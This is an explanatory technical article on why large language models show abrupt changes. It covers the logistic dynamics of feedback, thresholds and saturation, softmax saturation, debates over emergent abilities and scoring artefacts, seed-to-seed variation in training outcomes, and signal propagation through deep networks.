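# Feedback, thresholds and saturation as sources of abrupt behaviour in large AI models

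## Feedback, thresholds and saturation in a neural network

Large AI models are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token on average, falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and computing power. Individual abilities often improve less smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recounts the finding from 2022 that scores on particular tasks jump while total loss falls predictably. Failures can also appear suddenly. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, lists spikes in the loss during training and generated text that gets stuck repeating itself.

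Feedback, thresholds and saturation account for many abrupt changes in nonlinear systems, whose response is not proportional to their input. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. Negative feedback opposes a change and so holds a quantity near some level, as a thermostat does with temperature. A threshold is a value of some quantity at which a system's behaviour changes in kind. Saturation is the range in which a response is so close to its limit that further input changes it little.

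A microphone in front of its own loudspeaker shows feedback, a threshold and saturation. If each trip around the loop multiplies a sound by 0.9, a click shrinks to 12 per cent of its original loudness after twenty trips. With a multiplier of 1.1, it grows almost sevenfold over the same number of trips. The threshold is exactly 1, and above it the howl grows until the amplifier saturates at its maximum output.

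### What a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component, which compute a correction to add to each vector.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" vector for each position. It then multiplies a position's query with the key of that position and of every earlier one, which gives one score per key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head returns the weighted average of the corresponding values. For example, a head at the word "it" can bring in information from the noun that "it" refers to.

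The other component works on each position separately and consists of artificial neurons. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) describes a neuron as taking a weighted sum of its inputs and passing the result through a threshold function. One common choice outputs zero for any negative sum and the sum itself for any positive one. Older choices, such as the sigmoid, flatten out at both ends and so saturate. The bends in these functions make depth useful because, as Havlík points out, any stack of purely linear layers would be equivalent to a single layer. For example, a layer that triples its input followed by one that doubles it does the same as a single layer that multiplies by six.

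After the last layer the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. Softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is the sampling temperature, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely. A program then draws the next token according to these probabilities.

### Training, and the three loops

Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the network text in which the next token is known. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token, so it is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 4.6 when p = 0.01. The program then computes the gradient, which holds the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this with a new batch of text each time, a method called gradient descent. The optimisers that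 developers use for large models, such as Adam, also rescale the step for each weight.

A transformer therefore repeats an operation on its own result in three different ways, which Farid calls three clocks:

- **Layers:** x^(ℓ+1) = x^ℓ + f^ℓ(x^ℓ). The state x holds the vectors of all tokens, and f^ℓ is the correction that layer ℓ adds.
- **Training steps:** θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t). The state θ holds all the weights, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, the size of the step along the gradient.
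- **Generated tokens:** y_(n+1) is a random draw from softmax(z(y_1, …, y_n)/T), and the program appends it to the text. The state is the whole text so far.

Each loop allows feedback, because the next change depends on the present state. A small shift in a vector at layer 5 alters the correction at layer 6, which may enlarge the shift or cancel it. During training, the weights determine the gradient that will change them. Near a minimum of the loss, this feedback is usually negative, because the gradient moves a weight back when it has gone too far in one direction. During generation, the feedback is direct, because the model's output becomes part of its next input.

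The loops are nested, since producing one token or computing one gradient takes a full run through the layers. They also run at very different speeds, because the weights are fixed during generation and change only slightly at each training step. Text that a model generates can become training data, so the generation loop can feed into the slower training loop.

Farid, who argues for treating all three loops as dynamical systems, acknowledges that the analogy has limits. A model has between 6 and about 100 layers, whereas much of the theory concerns what happens after infinitely many steps. The data and the learning rate change during training. A growing text never returns to an earlier state, so a "loop" in generated text exists only in its most recent tokens.

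### The logistic equation

The simplest standard equation with both positive feedback and saturation is the logistic equation:

du/dt = r u (1 − u)

Let u be the share of a population that has caught an infection, t the time and r a growth rate. The factor u is the feedback, since more infected people infect more others. The factor 1 − u is the saturation, since fewer and fewer people remain to catch it. Starting from u₀, the solution is

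u(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t_half))), with t_half = (1/r) ln((1 − u₀)/u₀).

With r = 1 and a starting value of one in a million, u stays below 10 per cent for 11.6 units of time, then climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in 4.4 units. If the starting value is a million times smaller, u stays below 10 per cent for 25.4 units, but the climb still takes 4.4. A plot of the whole run shows a long flat stretch followed by what looks like the crossing of a threshold, which appears sharper when the starting value is smaller.

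The equation has no discontinuity, and no special value of u triggers the rise. The relative growth rate, r(1 − u), is highest at the start, when the plot looks flat. Near u = 1 the equation gives negative feedback, so if u drops slightly below 1, it returns.

The equation has a true threshold in r, at r = 0. The infection dies out if r is negative and spreads to everyone if r is positive. But this threshold is sharp only in the long run. If u starts at 0.01, then after ten units of time it is 0.0110 for r = 0.01 and 0.0091 for r = −0.01. A process with a fixed number of steps, such as a pass through a few dozen layers, therefore blurs this kind of threshold.

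Other equations do have a threshold in u itself. In du/dt = r u (1 − u)(u − a), with r positive and a between 0 and 1, u falls toward 0 if it starts between 0 and a, and rises toward 1 if it starts between a and 1. A single recorded rise is seldom enough to tell which kind of equation describes the system, so the experimenter has to start it from several values and see whether u falls back from some of them.

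### Softmax saturation

When softmax chooses between two options at T = 1, only the gap g between their logits matters, and the probability of the higher-scoring option is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

This is the logistic curve again, with the gap in place of time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the same formula for the probability that a rater prefers one of two answers, given the difference in their scores. As the gap grows, p changes at a rate of p(1 − p), which is the right-hand side of the logistic equation with r = 1.

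| Gap g | Probability p | Sensitivity p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

The sensitivity drops by a factor of about 5,500 as the gap grows from 0 to 10. An attention head with a gap of 10 between two positions puts almost all its weight on one of them, and small changes in the scores hardly alter that. Training also has difficulty changing these weights, because the gradient with respect to the scores contains the same small factor. At the network's output, however, the gradient stays nearly at full strength when the network is confidently wrong, because the loss there is −ln p, whose slope with respect to the gap is −(1 − p).

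The temperature T sets how steep the curve is, because the gap g is divided by T. The probability goes from 10 to 90 per cent as the gap increases by 4.4T, or 0.44 at T = 0.1. The curve is smooth at every positive temperature and becomes a step only in the limit as T approaches zero, where the program always picks the top-scoring token.

### Three senses of emergence

Machine-learning researchers most often call abrupt gains "emergence". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) established the usual meaning of the word. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collected results from the models of 2020 to 2022, mostly on tasks where the prompt contained a few worked examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit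 multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 2·10²² arithmetic operations, in a model with 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA did so at 10²³ operations and 68 billion weights. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its design might be the cause, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and broadly the same design, later beat chance.

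*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes accuracies for three-digit addition of 1 per cent at 6 billion weights, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Between the last two models, accuracy grew tenfold while size grew more than thirteenfold. The jump looks steep on a plot partly because the horizontal axis is logarithmic and there is no model between those two sizes. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six of their tasks improved even at sizes where the scores stayed near chance. Researchers have disputed ever since how much of the jump comes from the scoring rule. Wei and colleagues also warned that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not.

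Their definition descends from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody could deduce from a few of them. This older sense requires novelty but not a jump. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that treats novelty as the defining feature, gives examples of each without the other. The density of water jumps when it boils, but liquid and vapour differ only in degree, and water can change from one to the other without a jump if its temperature and pressure are varied along a suitable path. Conversely, some magnetic materials acquire new properties smoothly as they cool.

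Krakauer and colleagues say that emergence requires, besides novelty, a new, coarser description that still predicts what the system will do, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow from pressure and density without following any molecule. For a language model, this means finding a small set of internal variables that explain an ability well enough that the individual weights can be ignored. A jump in a test score is not evidence that such variables exist. A computer program missing its last line may fail completely and then work perfectly once the line is added, but nobody would call that emergence. Their candidates include a small transformer, trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, that formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in scale. They consider the evidence incomplete even in this case, since a later analysis described the representation as a large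 collection of separate rules of thumb.

Havlík disagrees, arguing that the abilities of these networks are genuinely emergent because an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network rather than to any single neuron. That description is fair, but it would cover almost anything a trained network does. With the stricter test, an experimenter at least knows what to look for. Common usage follows neither approach. According to Krakauer and colleagues, most of the roughly 100 papers covered by the 2025 survey equate emergence with a sudden gain.

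### Phase transitions in a finite system

Wei and colleagues also called their jumps phase transitions, loosely meaning dramatic changes that there was no reason to expect from smaller systems. Physicists use the term more narrowly. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) defines a phase transition as a point where a system's free energy is a singular function of quantities such as temperature, which means that the function or one of its derivatives jumps or becomes infinite. At a first-order transition, such as boiling, the density jumps. At a continuous transition, such as the onset of magnetism in iron, the magnetisation grows from zero without a jump, but its curve has a sharp corner.

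No finite system can satisfy this definition. The standard illustration is the Ising model, a grid of small magnets that point up or down and have lower energy when neighbours point the same way. Its free energy is −T ln Z, where T is now the physical temperature and Z is the sum of e^(−H/T) over all arrangements, with H the energy of each arrangement. A grid of N magnets has 2^N arrangements, so when N is finite, Z is a sum of finitely many positive terms that vary smoothly with temperature. Its logarithm therefore varies smoothly too, and the free energy can have a corner only when N is infinite.

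Real systems such as magnets are finite and have phase transitions, yet the theory puts phase transitions only where there are singularities, which finite systems lack. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) sets out this puzzle, and *Theories of Matter* (2010) gives the practical answer that transitions in nature look very sharp but are slightly rounded. A mug of water holds around 10²⁵ molecules, so many that the rounding is too slight to notice.

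The rounding is easy to calculate in the extreme case where N magnets are coupled so rigidly that they can only flip together. If each magnet contributes a bias g towards pointing up, the chance that the block points up is 1/(1 + e^(−Ng)), which is the softmax formula with the gap multiplied by N. This curve is smooth for any N, but it approaches a step as N grows, because the chance rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of 4.4/N in g. That range is 4.4 for a single magnet, 0.044 for a hundred and 0.00044 for ten thousand.

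Zhao proposes treating emergence in networks as a family of smooth curves that approach a sharp one, with a transition width that shrinks at a definite rate as the models grow. A network has finitely many weights, so it can at best approximate a phase transition in the physicist's sense. To show that it does, an experimenter who finds one steep curve still has to identify the quantity that corresponds to magnetisation, repeat the measurement at several model sizes and check that the transition narrows as predicted. The results that Wei and colleagues gathered did not include such a test. Krakauer and colleagues raise the further difficulty that temperature is a single number, while the "scale" of a language model consists of many.

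### The axes of abrupt change

Chinchilla has a quarter as many weights as Gopher, another DeepMind model, but took about as much computation to train. A jump in performance with "scale" may therefore be a jump with model size, amount of data or computation, which need not increase together. When models of different sizes are compared, each point is a separate model with its own training run, so nobody observes the change as it happens.

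During training, researchers can save one network at thousands of steps and examine its internals before, during and after a change. They can also vary the data while keeping the network's size fixed. Zhao describes a simplified attention model that memorises its training tasks when there are few of them, and learns to solve new tasks from the examples in its prompt when the training tasks are diverse enough.

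Changing the number of examples in a prompt, the length of the text or the sampling temperature can also shift a trained model from one kind of behaviour to another without further training. The length of the task can have the same effect. In the results that Wei and colleagues compiled, GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion weights, but four- and five-digit numbers only at 175 billion.

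A change can be abrupt in one variable and gradual in another. A logistic curve rises abruptly over time, but multiplying its small starting value by ten makes the rise happen only 2.3/r earlier, where r is the growth rate.

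## Scoring rules and chance differences between runs

A gradual change in a model can also look abrupt in its test scores. A jump on a plot of scores may come from the network itself, from the rule used to score its answers, or from chance differences between the few training runs plotted.

### Exact match

Many tests of language models use exact match, which gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^L.

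| Chance p of one correct token | Score, 5-token answers | Score, 20-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

From the top row to the bottom, p grows by less than a quarter, while the score on 20-token answers grows about seventyfold. A test with few questions exaggerates the effect. At p = 0.70, the chance of getting all 20 tokens right is 0.0008, so a model will usually score exactly zero on a 100-question test.

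In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this formula to argue that many reported jumps are artefacts of scoring. In their model, the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights N. Since the loss on a token is −ln p, the score is

p^L = e^(−L × loss), with loss = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Lengthening the answer makes the score a steeper function of p. On the usual logarithmic axis of model size, however, it only shifts the curve towards larger models, much as a smaller starting value delays the rise of a logistic curve. If α = −1, so that loss is inversely proportional to size, a 20-token answer needs a model 20 times larger than a one-token answer does for the same score. In both cases the climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes a 22-fold increase in size. The longer answer looks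 more abrupt because the flat stretch before the climb now falls within the range of sizes that developers have trained.

The formula can also be used to check published scores quickly, because −ln(score) equals L times the loss. For the three GPT-3 models that scored 1, 8 and 80 per cent on three-digit addition, −ln(score) is 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. These values fall almost in inverse proportion to model size over both intervals, so the three scores fit a smooth power law. The steepness of the fall still needs explaining, because a model's average loss over all text falls far more slowly with size.

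Multiple-choice tests distort progress differently. They usually give a point when the correct option has the highest probability, so with two options, a rise in its probability from 0.49 to 0.51 earns the whole point. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares such scores to a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply when the typical jump is close to a metre.

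### When token errors are not independent

The formula p^L assumes that all tokens are equally hard and that errors at different positions are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but defend the formula as an approximation whose curves resemble the published ones.

The exact chance of a perfect answer is the product, over all positions, of the chance that each token is right given that all the earlier ones are. Exact match therefore does not depend on what the model does after its first mistake, but the average share of correct tokens does. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors in generated text accumulate almost quadratically with length, whereas independent errors would accumulate in proportion to it. When errors cluster, p^L can be badly wrong if p is an average over generated answers. For example, if nine in ten 20-token answers are perfect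 and the tenth is wrong throughout, the average token accuracy and the exact-match score are both 90 per cent, but p^L gives 12 per cent.

Tokens also differ in difficulty. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose that an answer of n tokens contains only k "key" tokens that carry most of the risk, such as factual claims and logical connectives:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

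Here e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the rest. If a 20-token answer has two key tokens and the model never misses the others, improving accuracy on the key tokens from 0.80 to 0.99 raises the score from 0.64 to 0.98, which is too gradual to count as a jump. Arbuzov and colleagues put the share of key tokens at 5 to 10 per cent of ordinary text. They assembled the formula from other groups' findings, and say that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one test. Every digit of a sum is arguably a key token, so p^L should suit arithmetic better than essays.

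### Old results under new scores

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues queried four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, with two worked examples in the prompt. Under exact match, accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Under this score, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions, which showed that even the smallest model had above-chance accuracy. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. However, each smooth curve has only four points, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next one.

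They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. In a hand-made list of those abilities, jumps appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so jumps could also have appeared under other metrics. The LaMDA models' outputs were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues could change the metric on tasks where multiple-choice accuracy had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others).

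Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results with networks that classify handwritten digits and characters when they gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump, but not that this happened in any particular language task. The researchers say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

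### Jumps under continuous scores

Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities, replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of little use to them. This is a good reason to report exact match, and a sudden gain in exact match matters to users whatever its cause, but the gain is not evidence of a sudden change inside the network. Windows on Theory makes a related point about reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin the result. Researchers often do not know how to split such a task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it, so they may not have a smooth curve for the parts when they need a forecast.

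Wei also replied that some jumps appear even without all-or-nothing scoring. When models transliterated text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss on the correct answer also had a large kink as the models grew. On some BIG-Bench tasks, several partial-credit scores rose sharply at the same model size as the strict score. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, agreed in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that some jumps remain when the task has a single step or the metric is continuous.

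In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights at many points during training. On two collections of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the overall training loss had fallen to about 2.2, then rose gradually rather than leaping. The same bend in the curve appeared when they used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option.

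The Brier score had already been improving before the bend, but Du and colleagues do not accept this as a sign of progress on the task. Lower Brier scores are better. On a four-option question, a model that assigns a probability of 1 to an option chosen at random has an average score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, even though neither does better than chance at picking the right answer. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores could likewise come from models becoming less overconfident.

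Abrupt changes within a single training run can also persist when the score is continuous. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that language models switched abruptly between different behaviours during training, even when the score was the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. But scores on ten common datasets were stable throughout training.

### Two clusters of runs

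Most scaling plots show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of runs per size. They trained small transformers to count from one number to another, with 250 seeds at each size, and to add long numbers, with 200. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote their answers backwards and received hints marking each digit's position, which earlier work had found to help with longer sums. The researchers varied depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of attention heads per layer) separately.

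At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle the longer problems and those that had failed. The most common result on addition jumped from failure to success at a certain size. The mean accuracy, the share of runs that exceeded 20 per cent accuracy and the average score of those runs all changed much more gradually, except in the step from two layers to three.

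Suppose, for example, that successful runs score 90, failed runs score 0, and the success rate rises by 30 percentage points with each larger model size.

| Model size | Success rate | Mean score | Most common score | Chance that a series of single runs first succeeds here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 36 | 0 | 36% |
| 3 | 70% | 63 | 90 | 38% |
| 4 | 100% | 90 | 90 | 16% |

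A developer who trains one model at each size will see a jump from 0 to 90, which could occur at any of the four sizes. In the example, only the most common score changes abruptly with size. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that scores jumped with size for some seeds and rose almost in a straight line for others, with the same data and training settings.

A drop in the success rate can also make larger models look worse. On the counting task, mean accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks became wider. The average score of successful runs rose throughout, so the dip came from a temporary fall in the success rate.

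To check whether the clusters were an artefact of exact-match scoring, the researchers averaged the loss on the worst token of each answer. This measure varies continuously with the network's predictions. Averaging over every token instead can hide a single mistake that makes a long answer wrong. The addition runs still formed two clusters. On the counting task, the failing cluster was more spread out.

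### Minimum capacity and the first visible success

Every run failed at the longer additions until the model had three layers, or two heads per layer when the researchers varied width. At that size, which Zhao and colleagues call the minimum capacity for the skill, some runs suddenly did very well. Most runs succeeded only at a larger size. A plot of single runs doesn't separate these two sizes, because the size at which a particular run first succeeds depends on its seed. A model that lacks an ability may therefore still be large enough to learn it.

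Performance still changes abruptly with size at the minimum capacity, so the work does not attribute all emergence to chance. On the counting task, single-layer networks never succeeded on the longer sequences at any width, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. The estimated minimum capacity depends on the number of runs, since even 200 failures in 200 runs are compatible with a success rate of about 1.5 per cent.

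### Reinitialised layers in a large language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion weights, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then continued training the whole network on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different random replacements for each mixture they tested.

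With 5 per cent MMLU data, most of the 80 models scored close to zero. With 10 per cent, they split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25 per cent that guessing would give. Once the share exceeded 20 per cent, all 80 scored around 25 per cent or better. The models near zero did worse than guessing because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. The clusters thus differed mainly in the ability to give a valid answer, and much less in knowledge of the subjects.

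The clusters at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss on the MMLU test questions. Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest single-peaked distribution. A departure as large as the one they found would be very unlikely if the true distribution had only one peak (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss of the 80 models had a single smooth peak, so someone watching only that loss would have missed the split. A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored around or above the guessing level in every run with the same 10 per cent mixture.

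This test is weaker evidence about training from scratch than the addition experiments are. Most of the network kept the weights that Qwen's developers had trained, and the original model could answer MMLU questions. The experiment therefore shows that chance can decide whether a mostly intact model relearns an answer format. No one knows whether 80 full training runs would split the same way.

Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setting. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", English grammar requires moving the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front, while a cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The questions in the training data fitted both rules, and other sentences favoured one rule or the other. With six layers, most runs learned the grammatical rule and scored 100 per cent on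 sentences that tell the rules apart, but some learned the crude rule and scored zero. With three layers, most runs scored around 70 per cent and followed neither rule consistently. Averaging over seeds does not always turn a jump into a gradual rise. In this task, the mean score jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent when the share of sentences favouring the grammatical rule reached 10 per cent.

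### Averages and single skills

Other studies with several seeds disagree about how much chance matters. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 complete training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy on standard tests was mostly consistent across seeds. Only two runs were outliers, and both had spikes in their training loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in test accuracy between models of 1.3 billion weights, even when the order of the data was fixed and only the starting weights differed.

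Part of the disagreement may come from averaging. When van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers, they found only moderate agreement between seeds, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each run had an independent 50% chance of learning the answer to each of 1,000 questions, total scores would typically differ from their mean by only 1.6 percentage points, but any two runs would disagree on about half the questions.

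Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked at single skills instead, with ten seeds at each of the same five sizes. One test required the model to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Runs learned the skill at widely varying steps, with larger models learning it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the network, no more than 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is a continuous score, and looking at a single question rules out the effect of multiplying over many tokens.

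Variation in timing could explain why final scores fall into two clusters. Suppose every run follows a logistic curve, on which the climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes 4.4 units of time, and that the runs reach their halfway points at times spread evenly over 44 units. If we stop all the runs at the same time, somewhere in the middle of that range, only about one in ten will be partway through its climb. The rest will look like clear successes or failures, although every failure would have succeeded with more training. Alternatively, the training process may have a true threshold, so that some starting weights lead permanently to a different solution. The two rules in the grammar task look more like this case. Both explanations can produce the same histogram of final scores, but training the failed runs for longer can distinguish them.

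### Evidence for a real jump

A study has to report a continuous metric alongside the score users care about before anyone can attribute a jump in that score to the network. The probability of the correct answer is a good choice for single-token answers, and the loss on the worst token is a good choice for longer ones. Using the Brier score alone is risky, because it can improve without the model learning anything. The study should also state the number of test questions, since a score of zero out of 100 is consistent with a true accuracy of nearly 3 per cent.

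The study also needs many seeds. If 30 per cent of runs succeed at a given model size, three runs will all fail about a third of the time, and ten runs will all fail about 3 per cent of the time. Ten runs are therefore enough to notice that some succeed, but showing that outcomes form two clusters takes dozens. The study should include every run's score, because a mean of 45 could come from runs that all score 45 or from an even split between 0 and 90.

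Finally, it needs several scales below the rise, several within it and several above it. Depth, width and the amount of data should vary one at a time, because the minimum capacity needed for addition depended on both depth and width. Developers of the largest models can usually check the metric on outputs they already have, but they cannot afford dozens of full training runs at each size. When a single very large model gains an ability its predecessor lacked, nobody knows whether a second run of either model would have given the same result.

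## Signals that grow, fade or saturate across layers

If a jump still appears with a continuous score and across many seeds, its cause lies in the network or its training. The easiest loop to analyse is a single pass through the layers, because the weights stay fixed and the pass ends after a known number of steps. Each layer acts on the previous layer's output, so even a slight gain or loss per layer compounds with depth.

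### The order-to-chaos threshold

Take two inputs that are almost identical. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated how the difference between them changes in a wide, untrained network with random weights. On average, each layer multiplies the squared distance between the two signals by

χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q · z)²].

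Here σ_w² sets the spread of the random weights, and φ′ is the slope of the neurons' activation function, such as the sigmoid. The quantity q is the mean square of the neurons' summed inputs and often settles within four layers, and E is an average over a standard normal variable z. Small differences fade with depth if χ (chi) is below 1, which Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase, and grow if χ is above 1, the chaotic phase.

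| χ | Squared distance after 50 layers | Distance after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 1.01 | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| 1.1 | 117 | 10.8 |

With 50 layers, the change across the threshold is still gradual, because the squared distance stays within a factor of two of its starting value for any χ between 0.99 and 1.01.

The growth in the chaotic phase stops once the difference is no longer small. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives the rule for ε, which is one minus the correlation between the two signals:

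ε_(ℓ+1) = χ ε_ℓ − κ ε_ℓ²

The positive constant κ comes from the curvature of the activation function. The recursion is a stepwise version of the logistic equation, with χ − 1 as the growth rate. Just above the threshold, a tiny difference grows and levels off near (χ − 1)/κ. At χ = 1, differences still fade, but slowly. After many layers, ε approaches 1/(κℓ) whatever its starting value, so pairs of inputs that began with different degrees of similarity end up about equally similar.

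Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed in *Deep Information Propagation* that the threshold matters for training because the average squared gradient shrinks or grows by the same factor χ per layer as it passes back from the loss. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers to classify small images. In the ordered phase, training worked up to a depth of roughly 6/|ln χ|, which is 57 layers at χ = 0.9 and about 600 at χ = 0.99. They had no explanation for the number six. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, removed the threshold because two passes of the same input then give different signals. Switching off 1 per cent of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

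In a network of finite width, the factor by which each layer multiplies the signal also varies by chance. If it is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, its average is 1, but one layer of each kind gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the signal shrinks in most networks. Caesar calculated that, at one typical setting of the biases, tanh networks with N neurons per layer need a weight variance about 8/N larger to compensate. With 64 neurons per layer, this correction raised the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output from 8 to 83 per cent of its value at the output.

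### Saturated neurons and vanishing gradients

χ depends on the slope φ′ because the gradient is multiplied by φ′ at every neuron it passes through. A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so a chain of ten sigmoid neurons joined by weights of 1 reduces the gradient to a millionth or less of its original size. The slope of tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, is 1 at the centre but only 0.01 at an input of 3. A neuron on the flat part of its curve therefore passes very little gradient to the layers below it.

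The most common modern alternative, ReLU, has a slope of 1 for an active neuron (one with a positive sum) and 0 for an inactive one. In a random network about half the neurons are active, so χ = σ_w²/2 and the threshold lies at σ_w² = 2. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on every training example receives no gradient, so it stays inactive unless changes in earlier layers reactivate it.

In a tanh network, larger weights raise σ_w² but also push neurons onto the flat parts of the curve, where φ′ is small. These effects can balance at χ = 1 even when many neurons are close to saturation. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) found that such networks train less efficiently, so starting at the threshold is necessary but not sufficient for the best training.

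### Residual connections and normalisation

A transformer layer adds its output to its input through a residual connection, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Suppose each layer shrinks a small change in its input to a tenth of its size. Without residual connections, a stack of these layers would almost erase the change within a few layers. With them, each layer keeps the change and adds a vector a tenth as long. In an untrained network, that vector usually points in an unrelated direction, so the squared length of the change grows by a factor of 1 + 0.1² = 1.01 per layer, or about 1.64 over 50 layers.

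Normalisation divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. *DeepLoop* (2026) gives the two common placements, where g is an attention or feed-forward component:

- **Pre-norm:** x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ + g_ℓ(Norm(x_ℓ))
- **Post-norm:** x_(ℓ+1) = Norm(x_ℓ + g_ℓ(x_ℓ))

Post-norm resets the size of the stream after every addition. Pre-norm lets the stream grow slowly, and most large language models use it because it makes deep networks easier to train. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that if n components each add an independent vector of size c, the total has size c√n. A hundred additions make the stream ten times as large as one does. The components receive only the normalised stream, so their outputs do not grow with it, and the hundredth output is a tenth of the size of the total. This is negative feedback, because a larger stream changes proportionally less at the next layer.

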